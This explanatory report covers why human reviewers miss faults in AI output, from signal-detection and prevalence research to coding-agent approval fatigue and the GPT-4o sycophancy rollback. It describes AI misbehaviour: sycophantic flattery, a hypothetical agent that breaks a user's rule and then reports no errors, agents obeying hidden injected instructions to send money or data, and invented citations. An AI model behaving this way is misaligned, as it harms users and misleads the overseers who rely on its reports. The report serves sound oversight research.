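People also stop looking sooner when targets are rare. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (2010), Wolfe and Van Wert varied how often targets appeared. This changed how readily people called an item a target and how long they took to answer "nothing there", but not their ability to tell targets from other items. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that searchers have one threshold for calling an item a target and another for giving up. In a 2016 eye-tracking experiment by Peltier and Becker, with targets present 10% of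 the time, people had never looked at the target in 76% of their misses. Such search errors made up only about 30% of the misses in Kundel's chest x-ray study.

Early quitting cannot be the whole explanation, though. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, found the effect in people who continuously watched a moving display, where there was no separate picture they could stop searching early. Supervising an agent live is much like watching that display. But someone reading a finished log can quit early, and after fifty clean transcripts may well read less of the next one.

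A third explanation is that people see the target but answer too fast. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff asked twenty people to look for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Half of them could press a key during the next picture to reverse their previous answer.

| Pictures containing a tool | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed, correction allowed |
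|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before making corrections, the people who had the key had missed 8%, 19% and 27%, about the same as the others. 94% of their corrections turned a miss into a hit. Many participants evidently knew they had seen a tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit.

This experiment also shows that the arithmetic above can't distinguish stricter judgment from slips of the finger, because both lower the hit rate. Computed from the averages of the group without the correction key, d' is about 3.7 at all three levels of prevalence, while c rises from 0.6 to 1.0 and then to 1.4. People demanding more evidence would produce this pattern, but the corrections suggest that many of the misses were slips.

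Other results are evidence against slips as a general explanation for misses. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven ways of reducing misses of rare targets, and forcing people to answer more slowly did not work. Only bursts of common targets with feedback helped, and they raised false alarms. Fleck and Mitroff replied that the slowdown may have been too short to overcome the habit. They also doubted that slips explain misses in radiology, because a reader typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an x-ray, while their participants answered in under three seconds. By the same reasoning, slips are unlikely to cause misses in a forty-minute transcript review, but they are likely to when a programmer approves each of an agent's commands with one keystroke.

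### When rarity widens a category

In some tasks, people broaden their idea of what belongs in a category when examples of it become rare. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people dots that ranged from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. As the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 6%, participants began to call purplish dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, people judged neutral faces to be threatening, and when unethical requests became rare, they judged innocuous ones to be unethical. The effect persisted even when the researchers warned participants about it and paid them to resist it.

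Which way people shift seems to depend on feedback. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot task, with blue dots dropping from 50% to 10%. Each participant did the task once with feedback after every answer and once without. They became stricter about what counted as blue with feedback and looser without it. Their d' barely changed either way.

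Lyu and colleagues explain this by what people can keep track of. Without feedback, people can notice only how often they answer "yes". When that answer becomes rare, they may suspect they are missing something and start answering "yes" to borderline cases. With feedback, they can see their mistakes, and when targets are rare most mistakes are false alarms, so they answer "yes" less readily. In the example with 10,000 transcripts, false alarms were 98% of the original reviewers' errors. If half of the transcripts had been harmful, the same reviewers would have made 500 false alarms and 1,000 misses.

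The widening is less dependable than the low-prevalence effect. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, volunteers who judged skin lesions without feedback showed only a weak, statistically uncertain shift towards calling more of them diseased. Caruso and colleagues had experts and novices pick out cancerous blood cells in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, and neither group shifted significantly without feedback. In both studies, people became stricter when they got feedback. The low-prevalence effect can occur without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave none, but they told participants how common the tools would be. What people expect to find probably matters more than feedback itself.

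Reviewers of transcripts seldom learn whether they were right. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals who check identity cards, points out that nobody would need a screener if the right answers were already known. The feedback reviewers do get is one-sided. If somebody rechecks the transcripts they flag, they hear about their false alarms, but they usually don't hear about the harmful transcripts they passed. That should make them stricter about what they flag. Reviewers who get no feedback at all are in the position of Levari's participants, and may come to flag harmless behavior, such as a curt reply, because they have seen nothing worse all week.

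A wider category of harm does not make up for the misses. A reviewer who objects to a curt reply can still scroll past a changed account number at step 19, because reviewers can only apply the wider category to behavior they notice. The wider category can also distort the statistics, since the share of transcripts labeled harmful may hold steady as a model improves and the true share falls.

### Automation bias and complacency

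Rarity affects how people judge any material, but when the material comes from a machine, their trust in the machine also matters. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output or advice without checking it enough. A related problem, complacency, is the tendency to check a system less because it has worked well so far.

Even diligent reviewers can become complacent when faults are rare. Suppose that each check takes five minutes and a reviewer recognizes 80% of faults. If one output in ten is faulty, the reviewer finds a fault about once an hour. If one in a hundred is faulty, the reviewer finds one about every ten hours, and the many checks in between seem unnecessary. Skipping one saves five minutes and almost never has a visible consequence. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a theoretical analysis of how to govern AI output where errors have severe consequences, cites Bastani and Cachon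 as having shown that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate. It adds that verifying highly accurate output can therefore cost more than verifying worse output, and that even motivated supervisors can check only a limited amount.

When a model improves, reviewers can miss fewer faults in total even if they miss a larger share of them. If the share of faulty outputs falls from 10% to 1% and reviewers shift their criterion from 0.22 to 1.0, the number of missed faults in 10,000 outputs falls from 200 to 48. But the chance of missing any given fault more than doubles, from 20% to 48%. This matters most if the remaining faults are more serious than the ones the improvement removed.

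### Faulty advice with an AI label

Trust can also come from a label alone, before a person has seen the machine do anything. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (PNAS Nexus, 2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise with five answers, a list showing which were correct, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. In one version, four answers were correct and the work deserved an 8, so the proposed grade was too low. In the other, one answer was correct and the work deserved a 2, so the proposed grade was too high. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had proposed the grade, and the other half read that an AI system had. They then gave their own grade.

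Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's grade was from the deserved one. A teacher who accepted the 5 would be 3 points off. In the harsh version, teachers were off by an average of 1.39 points when the grade was labeled as a colleague's and 1.59 when it was labeled as an AI's. Adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and background raised the difference to 0.30 points, or 22% of the average error under the human label. In the lenient version, the label made no significant difference.

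The experiment is a good test of deference because the correct grade was easy to work out. Few teachers can have left a harsh grade standing because they could not find the error. But the label had a modest effect. Under either label, teachers removed about half of the three-point error on average, so most of what remained had nothing to do with AI. The teachers also saw no run of good grades that could have made them less careful, and their decisions about a survey vignette had no consequences for a real student.

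The reason the teachers deferred is less clear. After giving their own grade, they rated the grader's ability and sense of responsibility, and in a statistical analysis perceived ability accounted for 73% of the label's effect in the harsh version. Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers trusted the AI's harsh grade because they thought the AI was competent. However, on average, teachers in both versions rated the AI less able than the human colleague, which does not fit that explanation well. The effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, had higher degrees or were confident with technology, although some differences between groups were uncertain.

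*EduPanel* (2026) describes another experiment, in which experts rated teaching videos with help from an AI judge whose ratings included planted errors. The experts often noticed these errors. They agreed less with them than with correct ratings (AUROC 0.77), and they detected 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. But they revised their own ratings about equally often whether the AI was wrong (21%) or right (17%). That does not prove that the AI misled them, because an expert who disagrees with a bad rating has good reason to keep their own. Still, someone who looked only at the revisions would have learned little about which AI ratings were wrong.

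People can know that an AI makes mistakes and still miss a particular one. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified samples with the help of an AI whose advice was sometimes wrong. Of those warned that it could err, 93% later said they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of those who were not warned. Participants who made more errors by accepting the biased advice also tended to rate the AI as more helpful. The participants were not professionals, and the link between their errors and their ratings is only a correlation.

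### Approval rates for coding agents

Programmers who use coding agents approve many small actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was built to ask before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to the requests. Users approved 93% of requests, according to an earlier Anthropic figure quoted in the newsletter Resilient Cyber. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the share at 97%.

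Users who approve 97% of requests may still be reviewing them carefully, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic notes. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are dangerous. A careful user who rejects all 20, along with 10 safe ones, approves 97%. So does a user who rejects 3 dangerous requests and 27 safe ones, but this user lets 17 dangerous commands run. Telling these two users apart requires testing them with commands known to be dangerous.

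Hyrax, a software vendor, reports the results of such a test by Anthropic. People blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while an automatic classifier blocked 937, or 89%. People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests. Anthropic used this comparison to justify replacing manual approval with the classifier by default, so it had an interest in the outcome. Even so, 13.6% is a very low block rate, and it is far stronger evidence of misses than the 97%.

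The decline within a session fits complacency, but also a stricter criterion for rejecting commands, fading attention, and the habitual keystroke that Fleck and Mitroff described. Hit rates alone cannot distinguish these explanations. If users also rejected fewer safe commands, they had become more willing to approve everything, but if they still rejected safe commands as often as before, they had become worse at telling safe commands from unsafe ones.

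Users are much more willing to turn down a plan. According to Hyrax, they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work, and Hyrax infers that they read plans carefully but approve individual requests by reflex. That is plausible, but people may also reject a harmless plan because they prefer a different approach, whereas few have a preference about a routine command. Reading plans carefully also doesn't help when an agent departs from the plan, because the departure appears only in the commands.

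## Instructions and rating forms

What reviewers notice also depends on the question they are trying to answer. In 1999, the psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris showed people a video of two teams passing basketballs, one in white shirts and one in black, and asked them to count one team's passes. Partway through, a woman in a gorilla suit walked among the players. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding et al., 2024) reports that about half of the people counting the white team's passes failed to notice her. This is inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something fully visible but unexpected while concentrating on something else. Across several versions of the video, some with half-transparent figures, 58% of people counting the black team's passes noticed the gorilla, which was also black, compared with 27% of those counting the white team's passes.

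In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe ran a similar experiment with radiologists. They asked 24 of them to search five chest CT scans for lung nodules, and inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 missed it. Eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked directly at the gorilla, so a more thorough search might not have helped them.

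Radiologists don't expect to see a gorilla in a lung, so the result might not apply to real diseases. For *The invisible breast cancer*, Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) therefore used a real patient's scan that showed a breast mass 9.1 centimeters across and swollen lymph nodes, as well as lung nodules. They asked 50 radiologists to mark every nodule of at least 3 millimeters in a series of scans that ended with this one. Afterwards they asked about signs of other disease. Of the radiologists, 66% had missed the breast mass and 30% the swollen lymph nodes. Experienced radiologists missed the mass about as often as trainees, and those who were good at finding nodules did no better than the rest.

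Williams and colleagues then showed the same scan to 30 other radiologists and asked which abnormalities it contained. The answer form had boxes for lung nodules, a breast mass, swollen lymph nodes, pneumonia, a blocked lung artery and no major findings. One radiologist (3%) missed the mass and three (10%) missed the lymph nodes. The researchers did not assign radiologists to the two tasks at random, and the second group read only two scans, on their own devices. But those differences are unlikely to explain why the share who missed the mass fell from 66% to 3%.

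Hults and colleagues describe a similar gap with brain lesions. Sixty patients had known lesions on their MRI scans, and neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed them in 21. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients.

Hults and colleagues use the term inattentional blindness only for failing to notice things that people had no reason to expect. People who know that something may appear are instead dividing their attention. Those with better working memory and attention tend to be better at dividing it between several expected things, but a meta-analysis of 38 articles found little sign that such abilities help people notice the unexpected. A company that hires reviewers with these abilities may therefore catch more of the faults it has told them about, but few more of the kinds that nobody mentioned.

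### Noticing and reporting

Some people see more than they report. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) tested about 25,000 people in five experiments. In the first, participants judged which arm of a briefly flashed cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line also appeared. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 28.6% said no. The researchers then told them about the line and asked which side it had been on. Of those who had said no, 63.6% answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This would happen if about 27% of them had seen the line and the rest guessed, but many of them may instead have had a faint impression of it.

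In another experiment, some participants were asked whether they had noticed anything unusual even though nothing unusual had appeared. Only 7% of them said yes, compared with 71% of those whose screen had contained an extra object. The formula given earlier yields a criterion (c) of 0.45, meaning people were reluctant to say yes. Nartker and colleagues suggest that participants may doubt whether what they saw counts as unusual, or may worry that noticing it makes them look inattentive to their task. Reviewers could well have the same worries, though they usually have more than a fraction of a second to look.

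A box marked "other concerns" at the end of a rating form is a general question. In an experiment that Hults and colleagues review, 32 surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model of a head containing a stray screw and a misplaced optic nerve. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, four said yes. When asked specifically about the screw and the nerve, 13 said they had noticed at least one. Specific questions can also prompt people to claim more than they saw. Of the 17 radiologists who reported the breast mass in the first study by Williams and colleagues, three had just answered no to one or both of the general questions about the scan.

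The effect also occurs in reading. For *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave 90 physicians four written radiology reports and 12 minutes to describe any abnormalities, rate their seriousness and propose a next step. In one report, the researchers had inserted an out-of-place sentence between two sentences about the patient's bones and spine. Forty-four physicians got a version with a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, and 33 of them (75%) marked or commented on it. The other 46 got a version with a normal eye examination result, and only 10 (22%) marked or commented on it. In a trial run, colleagues who knew there was something to find had spotted it readily.

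Some physicians may have noticed the sentence but not mentioned it, because the form had no question about mistakes in the report itself. One wrote "ha, ha, ha" in the margin and drew a smiley face. Only one said they would contact the radiology department.

Like the eye examination result, the changed account number in the bookkeeper's transcript is easy to miss. A reviewer whose form asks whether the agent merged the duplicates correctly could confirm that each of the fourteen merged pairs was a duplicate and never think about the phone call.

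### Asking for security faults

Even a short instruction can change what code reviewers find. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 people, most with several years of professional experience, review 160 lines of new code for registering website users. The code contained two planted flaws. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also scrambled passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

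Braz and colleagues randomly assigned the reviewers to four groups. The first got no instructions about security. The second learned that the researchers were interested in security problems and read a definition of a vulnerability. The other two groups got the same instructions as the second, plus a checklist, and had to work through every item. One checklist had 22 items, adapted from a well-known security guide, and the other had only the seven relevant to this code.

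| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Braz and colleagues write that the instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of finding a flaw divided by the chance of missing it). Across both flaws, reviewers found 12% without the instruction and 54% with the instruction alone. That is about 4.4 times as many, still a very large effect for a few lines of text.

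The checklists made no clear difference, but with about 40 people per group, the experiment was too small to rule out a benefit of ten or even twenty percentage points.

The reviewers' explanations suggest that the instruction changed what they paid attention to but could not make up for missing knowledge. Reviewers who got no security instruction most often said they missed the password in the log because they were concentrating on something else, such as the structure of the code. Three said that finding a flaw like MD5 was not their responsibility. Reviewers who got the instruction without a checklist most often said they missed MD5 because they lacked knowledge or experience. One reviewer who had a checklist considered MD5 and judged it a good choice.

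This may also explain why a checklist helped these reviewers so much less than the list of abnormalities helped radiologists. A radiologist recognizes a breast mass as soon as someone asks about it. To find the leaked password, a reviewer must see that the program writes the failed database query to the log and then realize that the query contains the password. More than half of the reviewers with a checklist missed this, although an item on the list pointed to it. Some admitted that they had ignored the checklist or read it only after their review.

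Asking reviewers to look for one kind of fault may make them miss other kinds, as counting passes made people miss the gorilla. Braz and colleagues could not test this because they had removed every fault they could find except the two security flaws. They also did not report how often each group flagged sound code, so some of the improvement may have come from reviewers being more willing to report problems. A reviewer might notice MD5 but assume it is someone else's responsibility, and mention it only when the instructions make it relevant.

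### What a form cannot record

A reviewer can notice and record a fault without changing the result. Suppose a company scores its bookkeeping agents from 1 to 5 on finishing the job, clarity, politeness and obeying the user's rules, and averages the scores. The agent that changed the supplier's bank details without a phone call gets 5, 5, 5 and 1, an average of 4. A second agent merges thirteen pairs of records and stops to ask for the phone call. It gets 2 for finishing the job, 4 for clarity, 4 for politeness and 5 for obeying the rules, an average of 3.75. The agent that broke the rules scores higher even though the reviewer caught the breach. If the form has only one overall score, the reviewer does this weighing in their head, and nobody can tell afterwards whether they saw the breach.

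Separate scales help only if reviewers distinguish between them. Oliveira and colleagues, who studied chatbot answers to the cherry blossom request and others, found no standard set of criteria, so they compiled their own from several published frameworks. Their raters still frequently confused correctness, relevance, bias and consistency with one another. When raters confuse the scales, a good general impression raises every score, and a form with four scales provides little more information than a form with one.

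Side-by-side comparison has a different weakness. The reviewer picks the better of two answers, and unless the form has an extra option, they cannot record that both are bad. Developers commonly turn such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score r, and the chance that a reviewer prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

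P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, reviewers should prefer A about 73% of the time. If both answers contain the same dangerous advice and deserve ten points less, the scores fall to −8 and −9, but reviewers should still prefer A 73% of the time. The harm would show up only in comparisons with an answer that lacks it. Two answers from the same model may well share a fault, so reviewers can spend a long time choosing between bad answers without recording the problem.

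Forms that sort outputs into categories avoid this, but the categories have to fit what happened. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe one such form in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, a report by government testers from Singapore, Britain and elsewhere on whether AI agents commit fraud or leak sensitive information. In some tests, the agent had an ordinary task, such as reading a file, and the file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. The agent failed if it carried out any part of the hidden instruction, even if it did the ordinary task well.

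The agent also failed if it refused the ordinary task, so an agent that sent a stranger the user's money and an agent that declined to open a file count equally against the pass rate. The annotators recorded which kind of failure they saw, but a reader who sees only the pass rate cannot tell the two apart.

The human annotators could also mark a transcript "NA" when no category fitted, for example because a technical fault stopped the agent before it could do anything safe or harmful. The AI models judging the same transcripts were not told to use this option. Seah and colleagues excluded the NA transcripts when they calculated how often humans and AI judges disagreed, and noted that such cases are often hard even for humans.

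Another question on the form asked whether the agent's reasoning, actions and final message were consistent. An agent that carries out a harmful task and then says it refused would fail this check. The bookkeeper's agent, which reported no errors after breaking the user's rule, might fail it too. A question like this gives reviewers a reason to compare the final message with the steps before it.

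### Disagreement about harm

Even when a form has a box for harm, reviewers may disagree about what belongs in it. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues had people attack language models and rate how well their own attacks worked. Other people later judged a selection of the conversations, and agreement on whether the attacks had succeeded was low. The researchers had suspected that these ratings might depend on the kind of attack and the rater's background.

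The models in that experiment are long obsolete, but agreement between reviewers remains a problem. Im's two annotators agreed only modestly on whether an agent had followed a written policy, even though a written policy is considerably more definite than the word "harmful".

Low agreement causes misses when an organization combines ratings by majority vote. If only one of three reviewers considers an answer harmful, the answer passes. That reviewer may have been oversensitive, or may have been the only one who knew why the answer was dangerous, but the rating is outvoted in both cases.

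*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a review of 76 red-teaming papers, found that researchers often took their criteria for harm from earlier datasets, classifiers or judging instructions without stating them. The review also applied eight ways of evaluating harm to the same model outputs. The choice of evaluator and of the cutoff for "harmful" changed the share of attacks counted as successful and, in one comparison, which model looked safer.

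The cutoff for a successful attack can change which model looks safer. Suppose reviewers rate two models' answers to 100 attacks each, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). Model A gives 5 answers rated 5 and 30 rated 4, while model B gives 12 rated 5 and 10 rated 4. If only a 5 counts as a successful attack, A fails 5% of the time and B 12%, so A looks safer. If a 4 also counts, A fails 35% of the time and B 22%, so B looks safer. Even if reviewers read every answer correctly, a developer who chooses the model with the lower failure rate will accept different harms depending on a cutoff that may not appear in the report.

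The evidence from *What Counts as Attack Success?* is limited because its experiments used two models, two kinds of attack and prompts from one dataset. Its human labels came from one person, so the paper does not measure how much people disagree with each other.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 shows how forms and tests can outweigh what people notice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a detailed account of the episode. Sycophancy is the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI released the update to its GPT-4o model on April 24 and 25. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

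The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also noted that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

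Before the launch, the update went through several kinds of review:

- Automated tests measured skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good.
- Safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for false statements and deception, but mainly to track progress.
- In a trial with a small number of users, OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new model.
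- Experienced staff spent time talking to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that its behavior felt slightly off.

None of the tests that decided launches measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage it and the company had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not made that work part of the launch process. The testers did not report sycophancy by name either. Some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. They had apparently noticed part of the problem without recognizing it, and no test existed to measure it.

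OpenAI relied on the favorable measurements and launched the update. By Sunday, April 27, it saw that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The programmer Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over the vibe checks.

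The user trial was also a poor check on this update. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the update had trained the model to earn thumbs-up clicks. If flattery earns more of them, training will increase flattery, and the increase will look like an improvement in the trial. A thumbs-up also records only how someone felt about one answer. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

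OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to consider blocking a launch over deception or personality problems, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let some volunteers try new versions early.

OpenAI did not report how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine, so it is unclear how strong a warning their doubts were, even if they look like a clear one in hindsight. If such unease was rare, the company ignored a good signal, but if it was common, the doubts were weak evidence, and blocking every launch that felt slightly off would have stopped many harmless ones. OpenAI could find out by recording testers' doubts before each launch and comparing them with what happened afterwards.

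## Fluent, confident and long answers

Reviewers can see at a glance whether an answer is well written, but checking whether it is true takes work. Those who lack the time or knowledge to check tend to judge an answer by its smooth prose, sure tone, length, tidy formatting and references. This habit is sensible with human authors, because people who write carefully about a subject often know it well, but it fails when wrong answers look as good as right ones.

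How much a cue should count depends on how much more common it is among right answers than among wrong ones:

odds that an answer with the cue is right = odds before seeing the cue × (share of right answers with the cue ÷ share of wrong answers with the cue)

Suppose a person writes 100 answers and 80 are right. If 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones are polished, then 72 right answers and 6 wrong ones are polished, so 92% of the polished answers are right. Now suppose a language model is also right 80% of the time, but writes polished prose in 99% of its right answers and 97% of its wrong ones. Then only about 80% of its polished answers are right. A reviewer who trusts the model's polish as they would a person's expects one polished answer in 13 to be wrong, when about one in five is.

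### A sure tone

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors people find in it. Five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions. Hidden instructions told the models to sound authoritative and persuasive in one set of answers and cautious and unsure in another, while a third set had no such instruction. Paid crowdworkers, who could look things up online, marked whether each answer contained factual errors. The researchers then carefully checked a subset themselves.

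| Tone | Crowdworkers reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error | Highest possible hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors where the researchers found the most. If every error the crowdworkers reported was real and the researchers' subset was typical, the crowdworkers missed at least 43% of the faulty answers when the tone was unsure and at least 91% when it was assertive (last column).

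The exact figures are uncertain. The researchers checked only about 50 or 60 answers of each kind, so 24.6% amounts to roughly 14 faulty answers. They also knew what they hoped to find. The crowdworkers' figures combine several people's marks by majority, which can hide an error that only one person noticed. The unsure answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The errors in the assertive answers may also have been harder to find. Still, tone is the most natural explanation for such a large gap.

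The crowdworkers had little time to check the answers. They earned £0.60 for marking a pair, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to read the request and both answers and judge each answer for seven kinds of error. Looking up a single fact could take most of the time they had.

Hosking and colleagues also found that crowdworkers' overall impression of an answer affected judgments that should have been independent of it. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer that a model had written for a different request. The facts in these answers were no less accurate, and the instructions told crowdworkers to judge facts regardless of the request. The crowdworkers still reported more factual errors and more self-contradictions in these answers. A good impression may similarly make reviewers overlook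 real errors.

Reviewers are misled more when they give only an overall score. When a separate group rated quality from 1 to 5, refusals to answer lowered scores the most, and factual errors lowered them much less. Ratings of assertiveness and quality were strongly correlated (0.68, where 1 is perfect), although answers may also seem more assertive because they are good.

### Longer explanations

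A long explanation gives a reviewer more to check, but it can also make an answer look better supported. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) reports experiments with 301 people that separated these two effects. Each participant read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. Some questions were multiple choice, drawn from school and professional subjects, and others were trivia.

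With the models' ordinary explanations, participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.59 to 0.60, or a d' of about 0.3). The models' internal probabilities distinguished them much better (AUROC 0.75 to 0.78, or a d' of about 1). These probabilities come from the calculations a model uses to choose its words, and users do not normally see them. The explanations therefore left out useful information the models had about which answers were doubtful.

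In a second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, each explanation opened by stating that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, then gave a long justification, a short one or none. For one of the models, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. Participants trusted the answer more when the model said it was sure. They also trusted it more when the explanation was longer, which in signal detection terms is a shift in their criterion. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, stayed about the same, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for no justification.

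The participants had little else to rely on, since most lacked specialist knowledge and those who judged trivia were not allowed to look anything up. A specialist might use a longer explanation to find the mistake in it. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are also out of date. The more recent experiment by Friedman and colleagues found no consistent effect of length.

Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed the second experiment using only the ratings where the stated confidence happened to match the model's internal probability, so that doubtful answers came with doubtful wording. In this subset, participants' trust was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They did not choose more correct answers, because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not reveal the right one. A reviewer whose only job is to flag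 doubtful answers would still benefit. But a model can also assign a high probability to a wrong answer, and then wording that matches the probability would make the error sound just as sure.

### Convincing answers about code

Programmers can test an answer as well as read it, so they should depend less on its style. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), Kabir and colleagues collected ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. They checked each answer sentence by sentence and found incorrect information in 52% of the answers.

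Twelve people, nearly all of them students, then had 20 minutes to judge pairs of answers, one from ChatGPT and one from a person. They could search most of the web and run the code, and each ran code from at least one answer. They still missed 39% of the incorrect answers. Mistakes were especially hard to catch when checking them required setting up a program or reading long documentation.

When the researchers asked the 12 participants why they had missed errors, seven mentioned explanations that seemed logical and insightful, or solutions that were comprehensive and easy to read. Six mentioned their own lack of expertise, although familiarity with a topic was not significantly linked to missing errors in this small group. People's accounts of their own mistakes are weak evidence, but an analysis of 2,000 further pairs of answers fits what the participants said. ChatGPT's answers used about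 10% fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps", and 13% more words associated with confidence and influence. ChatGPT sometimes wrote that a solution "will certainly fix it".

In the experiment, participants preferred ChatGPT's answer about 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. The 77% sounds worse than it is, because ChatGPT answered five of the eight questions incorrectly, so picking among its answers at random would have produced a wrong one 63% of the time.

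Current models get far more of these questions right than the now-obsolete ChatGPT of 2023. But if developers remove the obvious mistakes first, the remaining ones may be harder to notice than the average mistake in 2023.

### References that support nothing

A reference looks like proof that somebody has checked a claim. Oliveira and colleagues asked chatbots some questions about things that do not exist, such as an "AI & Democracy Summit" in Brussels in April 2025. Google's Gemini confirmed that the summit had taken place, listed its topics and outcomes, and cited credible sources that were about AI and democracy but not about the summit. Another chatbot, LeChat, described changes made by a nonexistent UNESCO charter and also cited unsuitable documents.

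A reviewer can check whether a source exists, whether it is about the right subject, and whether it supports the claim. Gemini's references would have passed the first two checks. To notice that the summit was missing, a reviewer would have had to read the source with the summit in mind, which takes far longer than clicking a link.

In the same study, length was also a poor guide to quality. When asked about a bus passenger's rights after a delay, Gemini wrote 1,551 words, but Oliveira and colleagues judged that the quality did not match the length. LeChat's 386-word answer applied the rules for flights and gave a wrong telephone number for the bus company.

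### Length and formatting in preference votes

The French government runs *compar:IA*, a website where people compare two models' answers side by side and vote. Its operators acknowledge in *compar:IA* (2026) that some users may not read both answers carefully and may choose based on length, tone or formatting. They also mention evidence that the beginning of an answer disproportionately influences people's choices.

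Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed 137,293 votes from this site. They added terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model. For a single feature, such as the amount of bold text, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B + γ × d))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the models that wrote the answers, d is how much more bold text A has than B, in standard deviations, and γ is the weight of bold text. If γ is zero, bold text makes no difference.

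After adjusting for the other features they measured, Zilinskas and colleagues found that one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning, compared with 8.3% for length and 16.8% for a measure of varied vocabulary. The effect on any one vote is small, since 11.0% higher odds raise the chance of winning between two equally good models from 50% to 52.6%. But a model that uses more bold text in every answer gains a little in every vote. When the researchers adjusted the ranking for all the features, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places.

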